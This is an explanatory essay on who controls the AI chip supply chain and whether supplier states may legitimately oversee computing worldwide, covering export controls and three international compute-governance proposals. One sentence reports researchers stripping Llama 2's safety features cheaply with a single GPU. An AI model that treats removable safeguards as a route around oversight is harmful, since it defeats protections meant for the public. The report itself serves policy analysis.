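# Control of the AI chip supply chain as a basis for oversight of AI computing by a few states

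## Who makes AI chips and who hosts them

AI chips are specialised processors that do the arithmetic for training and running AI systems. *Compute* is the usual word for this computing power and for the chips that supply it. Training a frontier system takes tens of thousands of these chips, wired together in large data centres, and a single chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Very few firms can make them, and those firms buy their machines and memory from a handful of others. Nearly all the important companies are under the jurisdiction of five governments: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan (whose statehood is disputed). Here, *supplier states* means these five, and *buyer states* means the many states that depend on chips, tools or data centres governed by another state's law.

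A *chokepoint* is a step in a supply chain that so few firms or states can perform that they can cut others off. The United States has used several of them since 2020 to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Some writers see a broader use for chokepoints. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because large installations are hard to hide, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, capacity is measurable, and very few companies control production. The paper does not propose that supplier states police everyone else, and it lists the centralisation of power among the risks. But its premises can easily be extended to support worldwide *compute oversight*, in which a few states would know who holds large amounts of compute and what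 they use it for, and would set conditions on that use. Critics answer that supplier states have no right to such a role, that controls push buyers into making their own chips, or that only an agreement that includes the buyers and China could work. All of these positions depend on who performs each step of the chain, and under whose law.

### From design to finished chip

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the best-known AI chips. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip it sells for AI) above 90%, based on figures from 2021 to 2023. That share excludes the chips that cloud companies design for themselves, which have grown quickly. Google develops its chip, the TPU (tensor processing unit), with the American firm Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in a quarter to reach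 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 (one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2023). Amazon and AMD also design AI chips. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*, an analyst at KB Securities forecasts that Nvidia will account for 38% of the world's demand for AI memory in 2027, Google for 37% and AMD for 13%. Nvidia's dominance is therefore shrinking, but this changes little for the US government, since all of these firms are American. The main non-American designer is China's Huawei, whose 2026 output Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power.

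None of the four American designers owns a factory that can make its chips. They send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon called wafers. TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of the foundry market, Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, but these figures cover all contract chipmaking, including simple chips for cars and appliances, and so understate TSMC's position in AI. Samsung and Intel also run leading-edge processes, but a customer whom TSMC turns away cannot rely on a new plant being built soon, since CNAS says construction takes two to four years and sometimes longer. A small part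 of TSMC's production is shifting to the United States, where its first plant in Arizona already makes chips of a recent generation and it plans five more.

TSMC in turn depends on lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light. The finer the pattern, the more transistors fit on a chip, and a formula from optics sets the limit:

R = k × λ / NA

R is half the distance between neighbouring lines, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. The older method, *immersion DUV lithography*, uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and passes it through a thin layer of purified water between lens and wafer. Water bends light more than air does, which raises NA to about 1.35 and brings the limit down to about 36 nanometres.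 *EUV lithography* uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres. Even with a lower NA of 0.33, the limit falls to about 10. (Names such as "7-nanometre chip" denote a generation of manufacturing and no longer match any measurement on the chip.)

Chipmakers can get below 36 nanometres with the older machines by splitting one layer's pattern over several exposures. Each exposure must line up with the last. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that the added steps raise the chance of misalignment and defects, so fewer good chips come off each wafer. Chinese firms have had to use this method despite its lower yield.

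Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with mirrors from the German firm Carl Zeiss. The Korea Herald reports that each machine has more than 100,000 components and costs $200 million to $300 million, and that ASML makes about 70 a year. It also quotes a Korean lithography specialist who notes that Nikon and Canon, the Japanese firms that once dominated the field, never managed to build one. The Dutch government has jurisdiction over the finished machine, Germany over its optics, and the United States over the light source, which an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego.

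A chip factory also needs machines that deposit thin films, etch them away and inspect the result. The largest makers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. No firm has a monopoly across this group like ASML's in EUV, but a factory needs every type of tool and cannot make chips if one is missing. This dependence gives the United States much of its leverage over factories in Asia.

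AI processors sit idle while they wait for data, and ordinary memory chips cannot supply it fast enough. They therefore use *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which consists of several memory chips stacked vertically, connected through the silicon and placed right beside the processor. HBM made up about two-thirds of what the four American designers spent on chip components by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Three companies make it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%. Samsung may since have taken the lead. Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on export statistics, that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter,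 with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Both companies are South Korean, so the largest supplier is under South Korean jurisdiction either way.

The last manufacturing step, advanced packaging, joins processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC also does this step, and its packaging capacity was the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, before memory supply became the main bottleneck.

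| Step | Firms able to do it | State with jurisdiction | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Four large American designers; Huawei in China | United States | Forecast share of 2027 HBM demand: Nvidia 38%, Google 37%, AMD 13% |
| Fabrication | TSMC; Samsung and Intel well behind | Taiwan, with some plants in the United States | TSMC: about 90% of the most advanced chips; 72.5% of all contract chipmaking (Q2 2026) |
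| EUV machines | One: ASML | Netherlands (optics: Germany) | 100% |
| Other chipmaking tools | Several, differing by type of tool | United States, Japan, Netherlands | No single figure across tool types |
| HBM | Three | South Korea (two firms), United States (one) | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (Q2 2026) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC dominant | Taiwan | Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's process |
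| Data centres | Many; five American owners dominate | Host state and owner's state | Five American firms: 71% of AI compute (end of 2025) |

### Three holds on a data centre

More than one state may have power over a chip in a data centre. *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a paper from the universities of Oxford and Aalto, distinguishes between the amount of AI compute on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the firms whose chips power them. If an American cloud company runs a data centre near Paris on Nvidia chips, France can inspect the building and regulate what happens in it, while the United States can give orders to the company and decide whether more chips can be shipped there.

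The United States hosts far more AI compute than any other country. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries together have less than a fifth. Figures for China should be read with caution, as the Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a census of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large linked data centres. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips, and 24 of those countries had the hardware to train AI systems.

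Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5%. This is consistent with the 10% above because it leaves out smuggled chips and uses a different method. It also leaves out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Companies often use compute they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, rent almost all of the compute they use.

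*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined public records on 775 data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States to find out who operated them. American companies ran 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which the study used as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share by value was 56%. Chinese operators had 5% of total value. These numbers are rough because the data stop in the third quarter of 2024, mix planned sites with working ones, and identify no operator for projects worth 36% of the total. Still, the American share is awkward for governments that have paid for local data centres in the name of sovereignty, since a state may claim jurisdiction over its own companies wherever they operate. According to the study, whether a state can in fact read the data or restrict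 the use of a foreign site depends on its power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

Most of the world's AI data centres run mainly on American-designed chips. China is the exception. Huawei passed Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute there, at least by rated performance, after official Nvidia exports paused in 2025.

### How an export control reaches a factory in Taiwan

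An export licence is a government's permission to send a listed item to a particular destination or customer. The government publishes the list, and exporters apply for licences. In the United States, applications go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, and identify the goods, the buyer and the intended use. The Bureau can refuse a licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions, such as a ban on resale or a duty to report. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have their own licensing systems.

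An American licence requirement would by itself cover only goods that leave the United States, and most AI chips sold to foreign buyers never pass through the country. Two rules extend American controls to foreign-made products. The *de minimis* rule covers a foreign product if controlled American parts or software make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. The *foreign direct product rule* can cover a product that contains nothing American. It applies if the product was made with specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment comes from such technology, and is bound for a destination or customer that the rule covers.

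When a Chinese company designs an advanced AI chip and orders it from TSMC, the wafer may start and finish in Asia, but TSMC etches it with American machines, and the designers probably laid out the circuits with American software. If the chip is powerful enough to fall under the controls, TSMC needs a licence from Washington before it can ship. Hardly any advanced factory outside China works without American tools, so the rule covers nearly the whole industry, and a company that defies it risks penalties and the loss of those tools. American controls can sharply reduce trade between other countries. Samsung, a Korean company, shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, but according to Epoch AI, a new round of controls then nearly closed the Chinese market to its HBM.

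The record on chipmaking tools is less impressive. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study by economists at the European Commission's research centre, compared monthly exports of controlled and uncontrolled products from 2017 to August 2024. After the American measures, US exports of chips to China fell by 21%, while exports of chipmaking equipment from other countries rose by 66% on average, and from the European Union by 139%. Taiwan was the only other supplier whose exports of chips and equipment shrank. The estimates capture a net effect and cannot isolate how well the rule itself worked, partly because Chinese firms may have been buying ahead of restrictions they expected to tighten. But the rule did not stop other suppliers from selling a great deal of equipment that fell outside its terms or their own governments' controls.

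### Refusing, attaching conditions, observing

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is the standard account of this kind of leverage. They argue that global networks of finance and communication grew up for commercial reasons and came to run through a few hubs. A state that has jurisdiction over a hub, and domestic institutions capable of using it, can deny others access (the *chokepoint effect*) and see what passes through (the *panopticon effect*). Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries the messages banks use to order payments abroad. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks.

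Splitting this leverage over AI chips into three powers is useful because the states in the supply chain hold them unequally.

The power to refuse supply is the most secure. The Netherlands can withhold a machine that nobody else makes, and South Korea could withhold most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). At present, refusing also costs suppliers little. According to CNAS, when uncertainty over the rules stalled Nvidia's sales of one chip to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved the factory capacity to a newer model that American customers were already waiting for. In a glut, the same refusal would cost the supplier significant revenue.

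The power to observe is weaker than it is with SWIFT, which handles payment messages every day, whereas a chip passes through the factory only once. ASML need not learn which AI systems will run on the chips its machines print, and Nvidia may know who bought a chip without knowing what the buyer computes on it. Sastry and colleagues note that whoever possesses a chip controls its network connection and can exclude others from it, which leaves the original supplier without access. Cloud operators are the closest equivalent to SWIFT in this chain, because their customers return to the same machines each day and leave a record of how much they use. The United States has most of the data centres and most of the large operators, so it has some power to observe. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can withhold much of what chip production needs, but they can observe very little of how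 the chips are used.

Attaching conditions means allowing supply as long as the buyer does or refrains from certain things. A licence can include such conditions, but they can be enforced only if the supplier can detect a breach and still has something to withhold, such as the next shipment or access to a rented machine. This power therefore depends on the other two.

The argument for compute oversight requires a state to be able to refuse access to compute, observe its use and attach conditions to it. If a state can only refuse access, it can limit how much compute others have but cannot learn what they do with the compute they already hold. Observation alone would not let it act on what it learns. Without the power to attach conditions, a supplier that found a dangerous use could cut the user off but could not set terms for continued use.

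## The case for oversight by the states that supply chips

The case for letting supplier states oversee the world's large-scale AI computing combines claims about technology and international politics with a moral claim. Its steps are as follows.

1. The most capable AI systems need very large amounts of compute.
2. Governments can detect compute on that scale, keep it from particular users and measure it.
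3. A few firms, under a few governments, control its supply.
4. Those governments can therefore set conditions on advanced AI development everywhere.
5. Advanced AI developed in one country can do grave harm in others.
6. An agreement among all states would come too late or demand too little.
7. If a few states can prevent grave harm that nobody else will prevent in time, they should do so.

Conclusion: the supplier states should set conditions on large-scale AI development everywhere.

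The claims about compute and its supply come from Sastry and colleagues. Other writers have designed institutions that would use control over the chip supply internationally. Their designs are milder than the bare conclusion because each gives an international body some role in setting standards or checking on buyers.

### Why compute

Developers have improved AI systems largely by training them with more compute. According to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), the compute used for leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

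Sastry and colleagues want regulators to watch how AI systems are developed, by tracking what goes into them, as well as how people use the finished systems. They think that regulating use alone, as governments do with most products, would miss the worst dangers. Running one copy of a trained model takes little compute, so anyone who obtains its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model) can run it in secret. Some harms also spread far from where someone used the system. For example, a person who designs a new pathogen with an AI system's help can send the design anywhere.

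Compute is the easiest of these inputs to control because a chip has a fixed capacity, and two users cannot use the same part of it at once. Datasets and algorithms are easy to copy once someone publishes them, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties limit how far a state may control researchers.

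Large data centres are also conspicuous. One like that used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, probably has a power capacity above 100 megawatts, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of that size existed that year. Someone could still hide one underground or inside a factory, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. Finding a data centre also doesn't show what its chips are doing, so the owner has to monitor the work and report it.

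Controls on AI chips for data centres would affect very little other computing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that these chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A government could regulate them without restricting phones, cars or home computers.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the concentration of the AI chip supply chain with that of nuclear technology. It notes that each of the dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which governments coordinate their nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 makers worldwide. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one maker.

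The number of makers matters because a refusal works only if every maker joins it. If a good has 59 makers, a buyer refused by 58 of them can still order from the last one. Only ASML makes EUV machines, so its refusal alone is enough. This comparison covers only the power to refuse, and a buyer with enough money and time can add to the number of makers by becoming one.

### The authors' own warnings

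Sastry and colleagues discuss at length how governing compute could fail or do harm. One difficulty is that developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance. But the most advanced systems have needed more and more compute, so supplier states could keep their leverage over the leading developers while losing control over the spread of older capabilities.

The falling cost of training weakens the case for oversight more for some dangers than for others. Control over the leading developers stays useful if the danger comes from having a better system than everyone else, as it might in a contest between hackers and defenders. But some dangers arise once a system reaches a fixed level of capability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Control over compute only delays these dangers, because training gets cheaper until many more people can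 build such a system.

Some dangerous systems may never need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. People can also alter a finished model cheaply. Sastry and colleagues describe researchers who used $200 and a single GPU to remove the safety features of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. Supplier states could not stop either kind of work by withholding large shipments of chips.

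Other warnings concern abuse. If cloud companies must report on their customers, they may expose private information and trade secrets. A hacker could also use a switch that lets a regulator disable chips remotely. Officials with authority over a resource that the whole economy needs could favour certain companies or suppress dissent. In their shorter article, Heim and colleagues conclude that some things "are better ungoverned".

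Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails. Governments should exclude small-scale computing, protect privacy, and use compute controls only where the possible harm is too great for later penalties to make up for. They should also review the rules at least once a year and bind regulators with legal safeguards such as judicial review and public reporting. These legal safeguards are mostly domestic. A company that loses its chips under its own country's law may be able to challenge the decision in court, but a foreign government that loses its supply would have no such recourse unless the supplier states created it.

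The paper also warrants some caution because several of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point this out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, and call it healthy for readers to suspect a bias toward AI developers.

### Why a few states would act first

The usual reason for states that supply chips to set conditions abroad is that AI can cause harm across borders. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, observe that people can reach many AI systems online from any country, and that thieves may copy the systems that companies keep private. Someone could also release a pathogen far from where an AI system helped to design it. A state with strict rules is therefore still exposed to harm from AI in states with lax ones.

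Competition between governments makes this worse. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) says governments may loosen their laws to attract capital and talent, even though a catastrophe would hurt them all. Belfield calls the extreme case a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with weak regulation as a tax haven attracts money with low taxes.

Trager and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that all states will agree soon. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council all want safe aviation and want to keep nuclear weapons from other states, but their interests in regulating AI partly diverge. Trager and colleagues are therefore unsure whether a UN body could regulate AI. They also cite research that found most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, though treaties tied to trade did better.

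Nuclear history also suggests that international oversight is slow to set up. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, but Belfield notes that states settled its model agreement on inspections only in the early 1970s. This also counts against oversight by supplier states, because they too would need a system of inspection, and involving fewer governments would not by itself solve the technical problems.

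Trager and colleagues accept that a small group of states may have to begin. They want others to join over time, and think a smaller arrangement could push a broad set of states toward agreement. Their reasoning supports letting a few states go first, but it does not give those states a permanent claim to write the rules.

### Three proposals

Belfield models his proposal on the nuclear regime. The IAEA sets safeguards and inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts its members' exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with those safeguards. An International AI Agency would develop safeguards for frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable systems, and monitor whether states follow them. Members of a *Secure Chips Agreement* would then export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that comply.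 The five supplier states would be enough to run the agreement.

He would build the agreement in four phases:

1. Companies report every transfer of an advanced chip to a registry. Six companies could start it: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for passing its chips only to permitted customers, and auditors make random checks.
3. Makers build security features into the chips. One such feature answers a coded signal, and the delay shows whether the chip is where its owner claims. Another stops the chip from working properly unless it keeps receiving digital permission.
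4. Members withhold advanced chips from states outside the regime.

The threat in the last phase is effective because a stockpile of chips loses much of its value within a few years. A state that wants to keep up must therefore continue to buy new chips.

Belfield raises objections to his own scheme. The NPT has drawn criticism for dividing states into those that may hold a dangerous capability and those that may not, and a chip agreement would invite the same complaint. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the limits. Smuggling chips and making them domestically would become more profitable, and relations with China could suffer. His main reply is that American export controls already have these effects, and that his agreement would at least give excluded states a way back in. That reply depends on how strict the controls are, because if the United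 States let companies sell advanced chips freely to China, the agreement would look like a new restriction.

Trager and colleagues begin with the example of civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits national regulators. The United States also makes its own assessments and can bar the airlines of a country that falls short of the standards. Lax regulators therefore face pressure from governments that close their markets.

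One proposal is an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify whole jurisdictions and leave national regulators to supervise companies. One possible standard would require states to license AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Data-centre operators would have to account for their chips, refuse unlicensed developers and report when a customer trains a frontier system. A small state that lacks the expertise could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies. Countries with leading developers would run their own inspections, which lowers the risk that foreign inspectors steal trade secrets.

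Certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, presents exclusion from valuable trade as the penalty for failing certification. In a stronger version, a state would have to enforce these bans to be certified itself. Governments often hope that somebody else will take on the burden of punishing a rule-breaker. Under this version punishment would be the default, and a government that wanted to avoid it would have to get the rules changed. The arrangement would be fragile, however, because it could start to unravel if a few large markets left.

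This scheme depends less on chips than Belfield's does. The larger the members' markets, the more pressure an import ban exerts, so a country like India could add to that pressure without making advanced chips. The ban could also keep working after the chokepoints are gone. But it would be hard to apply, because customs officers can inspect a crate of processors but can't see which AI system helped to design a product. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

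O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, puts more weight on what buyers receive. His *Chips for Peace* takes its name from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which laid the basis for sharing civilian nuclear technology under international rules. Members would make three commitments:

- to regulate frontier AI at home
- to share its benefits
- to keep high-risk systems away from states outside the agreement

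The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, because together they account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted the terms.

The benefits could include subsidised access to AI models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity for running them, or cash. O'Keefe wants the receiving states to take the lead in saying what would make the bargain attractive, partly because some governments in the Global South feel that nuclear benefit-sharing fell short of its promises. He also warns that a state that had received chips or model weights could leave the agreement and keep them. Access to models that run in another country avoids this problem but leaves the receiving state as dependent as before.

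### One cluster under three sets of rules

Suppose a state with no chip industry wants 100,000 chips, each about as powerful as Nvidia's H100, for a private AI company on its territory. Sastry and colleagues assume in one of their calculations that an H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second at its peak and achieves 30% of that in training. The whole cluster would then perform

100,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

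Trager and colleagues suggest requiring licences for models that take more than 10²⁴ operations to train and for data centres with at least 1,000 chips. The cluster would have a hundred times that many chips and could reach 10²⁴ operations in about nine hours. It would need 39 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, which Belfield describes as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny.

| | Secure Chips Agreement | Certification by the IAIO | Chips for Peace |
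|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must accept | Safeguards on frontier training, tracking of its chips, perhaps controls built into them | Licences for large models, their developers and data centres; perhaps trade bans on uncertified states | Safety rules for frontier AI, and measures to keep high-risk systems from non-members |
| What it gets | Advanced chips | Access to members' markets, and to chips where members tie exports to certification | Advanced chips and software, and a share of AI's benefits |
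| Who checks | National regulator, International AI Agency, auditors of chip holders | National regulator checks companies; IAIO checks the regulator | National regulator, international inspectors, other member states |
| What follows a breach by the state | No further advanced chips; perhaps remote shutdown | Loss of certification, and with it of trade | Expulsion, and loss of access to advanced chips and software |

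Suppose the company trains a dangerous system without permission. Under certification, the state could keep its certificate if its regulator caught and punished the company, because the IAIO judges whether the state enforces its rules. If the regulator ignored the violation, the state itself would be at fault. O'Keefe also relies on national regulators, and would back them with inspections, evaluations by other members and, in practice, the intelligence services of powerful states. Belfield has the international agency help with monitoring but lets the participating states reassess a country that later complies, which suggests that the suppliers would still make the final decision.

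Timing is a weakness in all three schemes. Their main penalty is the loss of future trade, but the chips for this cluster have already arrived. The company could finish its 39-day training run long before a missed delivery made much difference. Chips that need regular permission to run would solve this problem, but they would also let foreign governments shut down part of the buyer's economy, and Sastry and colleagues call enforcement through chips highly speculative. Without such chips, suppliers must rely on the buyer's fear of falling behind later.

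The case changes again if the government runs the cluster for its armed forces. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their proposal because they expect slower progress there. O'Keefe's proposal covers frontier AI in general, but he warns that states may find it harder to regulate their own projects than private ones. So a buyer could accept civilian oversight and still keep its most sensitive work hidden.

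### Which premises are factual and which are moral

The answers to three empirical questions can change: whether frontier AI needs vast compute, whether governments can find and measure it, and who supplies it. Belfield says his proposals would lose much of their motivation if more compute stopped improving performance, if algorithms became much more efficient, or if developers could train large systems across many scattered sites.

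The claim that supplier states can use concentrated supply to impose conditions on everyone is also empirical, and it rests on more assumptions than any other step in the argument. For it to hold, supplier states must be able to learn how buyers use their chips. They must also act together, because a buyer that rejects one government's terms will look for another supplier. Refusals to sell must not drive buyers to build their own chips faster than the suppliers can adapt. And the compute already outside the suppliers' reach must stay small enough that their conditions still cover most of the dangerous work. O'Keefe accepts that his plan would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and remained outside the plan.

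The claim that universal agreement would come too late depends partly on forecasts of how fast AI will advance and how fast diplomats can work. It also depends on a value judgement about how much risk people should have to bear during negotiations. Those who think an agreement that includes the buyers and China is achievable will see less need for the suppliers to act alone.

The argument's moral premise is a duty to prevent grave harm. Few people would reject this duty in general, but they disagree about how far it extends. It might justify refusing to sell a dangerous product without giving the seller a right to supervise how other countries run their data centres. Someone could accept every factual claim in the argument and still hold that buyer states must have a say in the rules, or a means of appeal, before they owe the suppliers any obedience.

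## The objection that supplier states have no right to oversee everyone else

A state that can cut off another country's chip supply can usually make that country comply with its demands, but critics deny that this power gives it any authority over that country.

Political philosophers call such authority *legitimacy*. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) distinguish two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it really has that right. By ruling they mean issuing rules and trying to secure compliance by penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience. An institution has the right to rule only if it is morally justified in doing this and those under its rules have reasons to follow them, or at least not to obstruct them, that don't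 depend on thinking each rule is good. For example, a club member has such a reason because she agreed to the club's rules when she joined.

A defender of export controls might reply that a seller needs no right to rule, since anyone may decline to sell. This is a good reply when a state refuses to supply its own goods. It is weaker for the foreign direct product rule, through which the United States can forbid a Taiwanese company to sell chips made in Taiwan to a third country. It fails for conditions on use, such as the US rule of November 2026 that requires data centres anywhere in the world to get an American licence before they supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a note from an American law firm, notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that renting out computing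 power fell outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. A government that tells a Malaysian company which customers it may serve, under threat of penalties, is ruling in Buchanan and Keohane's sense.

### Why the power to withhold chips gives no right to rule

The first complaint is that people outside the supplier states have no say in the rules. American officials answer to a president and a Congress that Brazilians and Malaysians cannot vote out. Buchanan and Keohane regard this as a general flaw of democracies, which must respond to their own citizens but can ignore foreigners whose interests they seriously harm. Foreigners can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027, but it took effect when it was published on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already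 serve Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and two-thirds of that time will have passed when the comment period closes.

A second ground comes from republican political philosophers, who hold that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, even if no interference ever occurs. They call this condition *domination*. Philip Pettit, whose book *Republicanism* (1997) revived the idea, uses the example of a slave with a kind master. The master may leave the slave alone for years, but the slave still lives at his mercy and must take care not to displease him. By the same reasoning, a supplier state could dominate another country without ever withholding chips from it.

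The recent history of American chip rules gives buyers some reason to see themselves this way. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and capped the computing power that most companies in the middle tier could import. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates in that tier. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that the administration did not say what might replace it. The government formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, in the same document that imposed a new licence requirement on Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.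 The Secretary of Commerce can extend that requirement to other countries after consulting national security officials, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

A Malaysian company planning a data centre has seen its terms change three times in 22 months, and its government could not block any of the changes. On the republican view, the looser terms of May 2025 did not make the company any freer, because Washington could withdraw them as easily as it had granted them. This argument depends on the chokepoint, however, because sellers who change their terms do not have this power over buyers who can go elsewhere.

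The third ground is commercial rivalry. An American-owned cloud company can install advanced chips in São Paulo without a licence, as long as the exporter sends monthly reports to the Bureau. A Brazilian competitor must apply for one and wait. ABES, a trade association for about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, says in Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026) that this could make competition unequal and may also hurt universities and research centres. The rule also gives buyers a reason to rent from American companies instead of owning chips. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, says it will burden anyone who wants to own chips, including telecoms companies and national AI projects, while firms that rent from an American cloud company will notice it less.

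The exemption has a plausible security reason, since Washington can punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. But it also gives American companies a commercial advantage, and a Brazilian firm that loses a contract while it waits cannot tell whether security or commercial advantage shaped the rule. Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues (2026) take the complaint further in *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem*, concluding from a two-day workshop with experts in Europe that the cost of entering the chip industry, together with export controls, shuts smaller economies out of shaping AI. The workshop recorded some specialists' views of the industry but did not measure how much export controls add to the cost.

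### An export licence under Buchanan and Keohane's standard

Buchanan and Keohane reject the simplest test of legitimacy, the consent of every state, because a government that abuses its own people cannot confer legitimacy and because the test would give tyrannies a veto. They also consider the consent of democracies alone insufficient. A weak democracy can hardly refuse to join the World Trade Organization, since staying out would do it too much harm, and consent given under such pressure is little evidence of legitimacy. A country that can buy advanced chips only from the supplier states is in much the same position. Buchanan and Keohane also rule out a worldwide democracy for now, because there is no global public that could run one.

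They instead propose a combination of tests. An institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, and without it there is a strong presumption that the institution is illegitimate. It should also meet three substantive criteria: minimal moral acceptability, comparative benefit and institutional integrity. It should be accountable and transparent enough for outsiders to judge whether it meets them. An institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger the more of these three criteria it meets and the better it meets them.

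Buchanan and Keohane wrote their tests of legitimacy for bodies that states create together, like the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. An American export licence is issued by a single government, so it starts without the consent that such bodies have. But anyone who claims that this government may oversee computing everywhere is claiming a similar kind of authority for it, so it is fair to apply the same tests.

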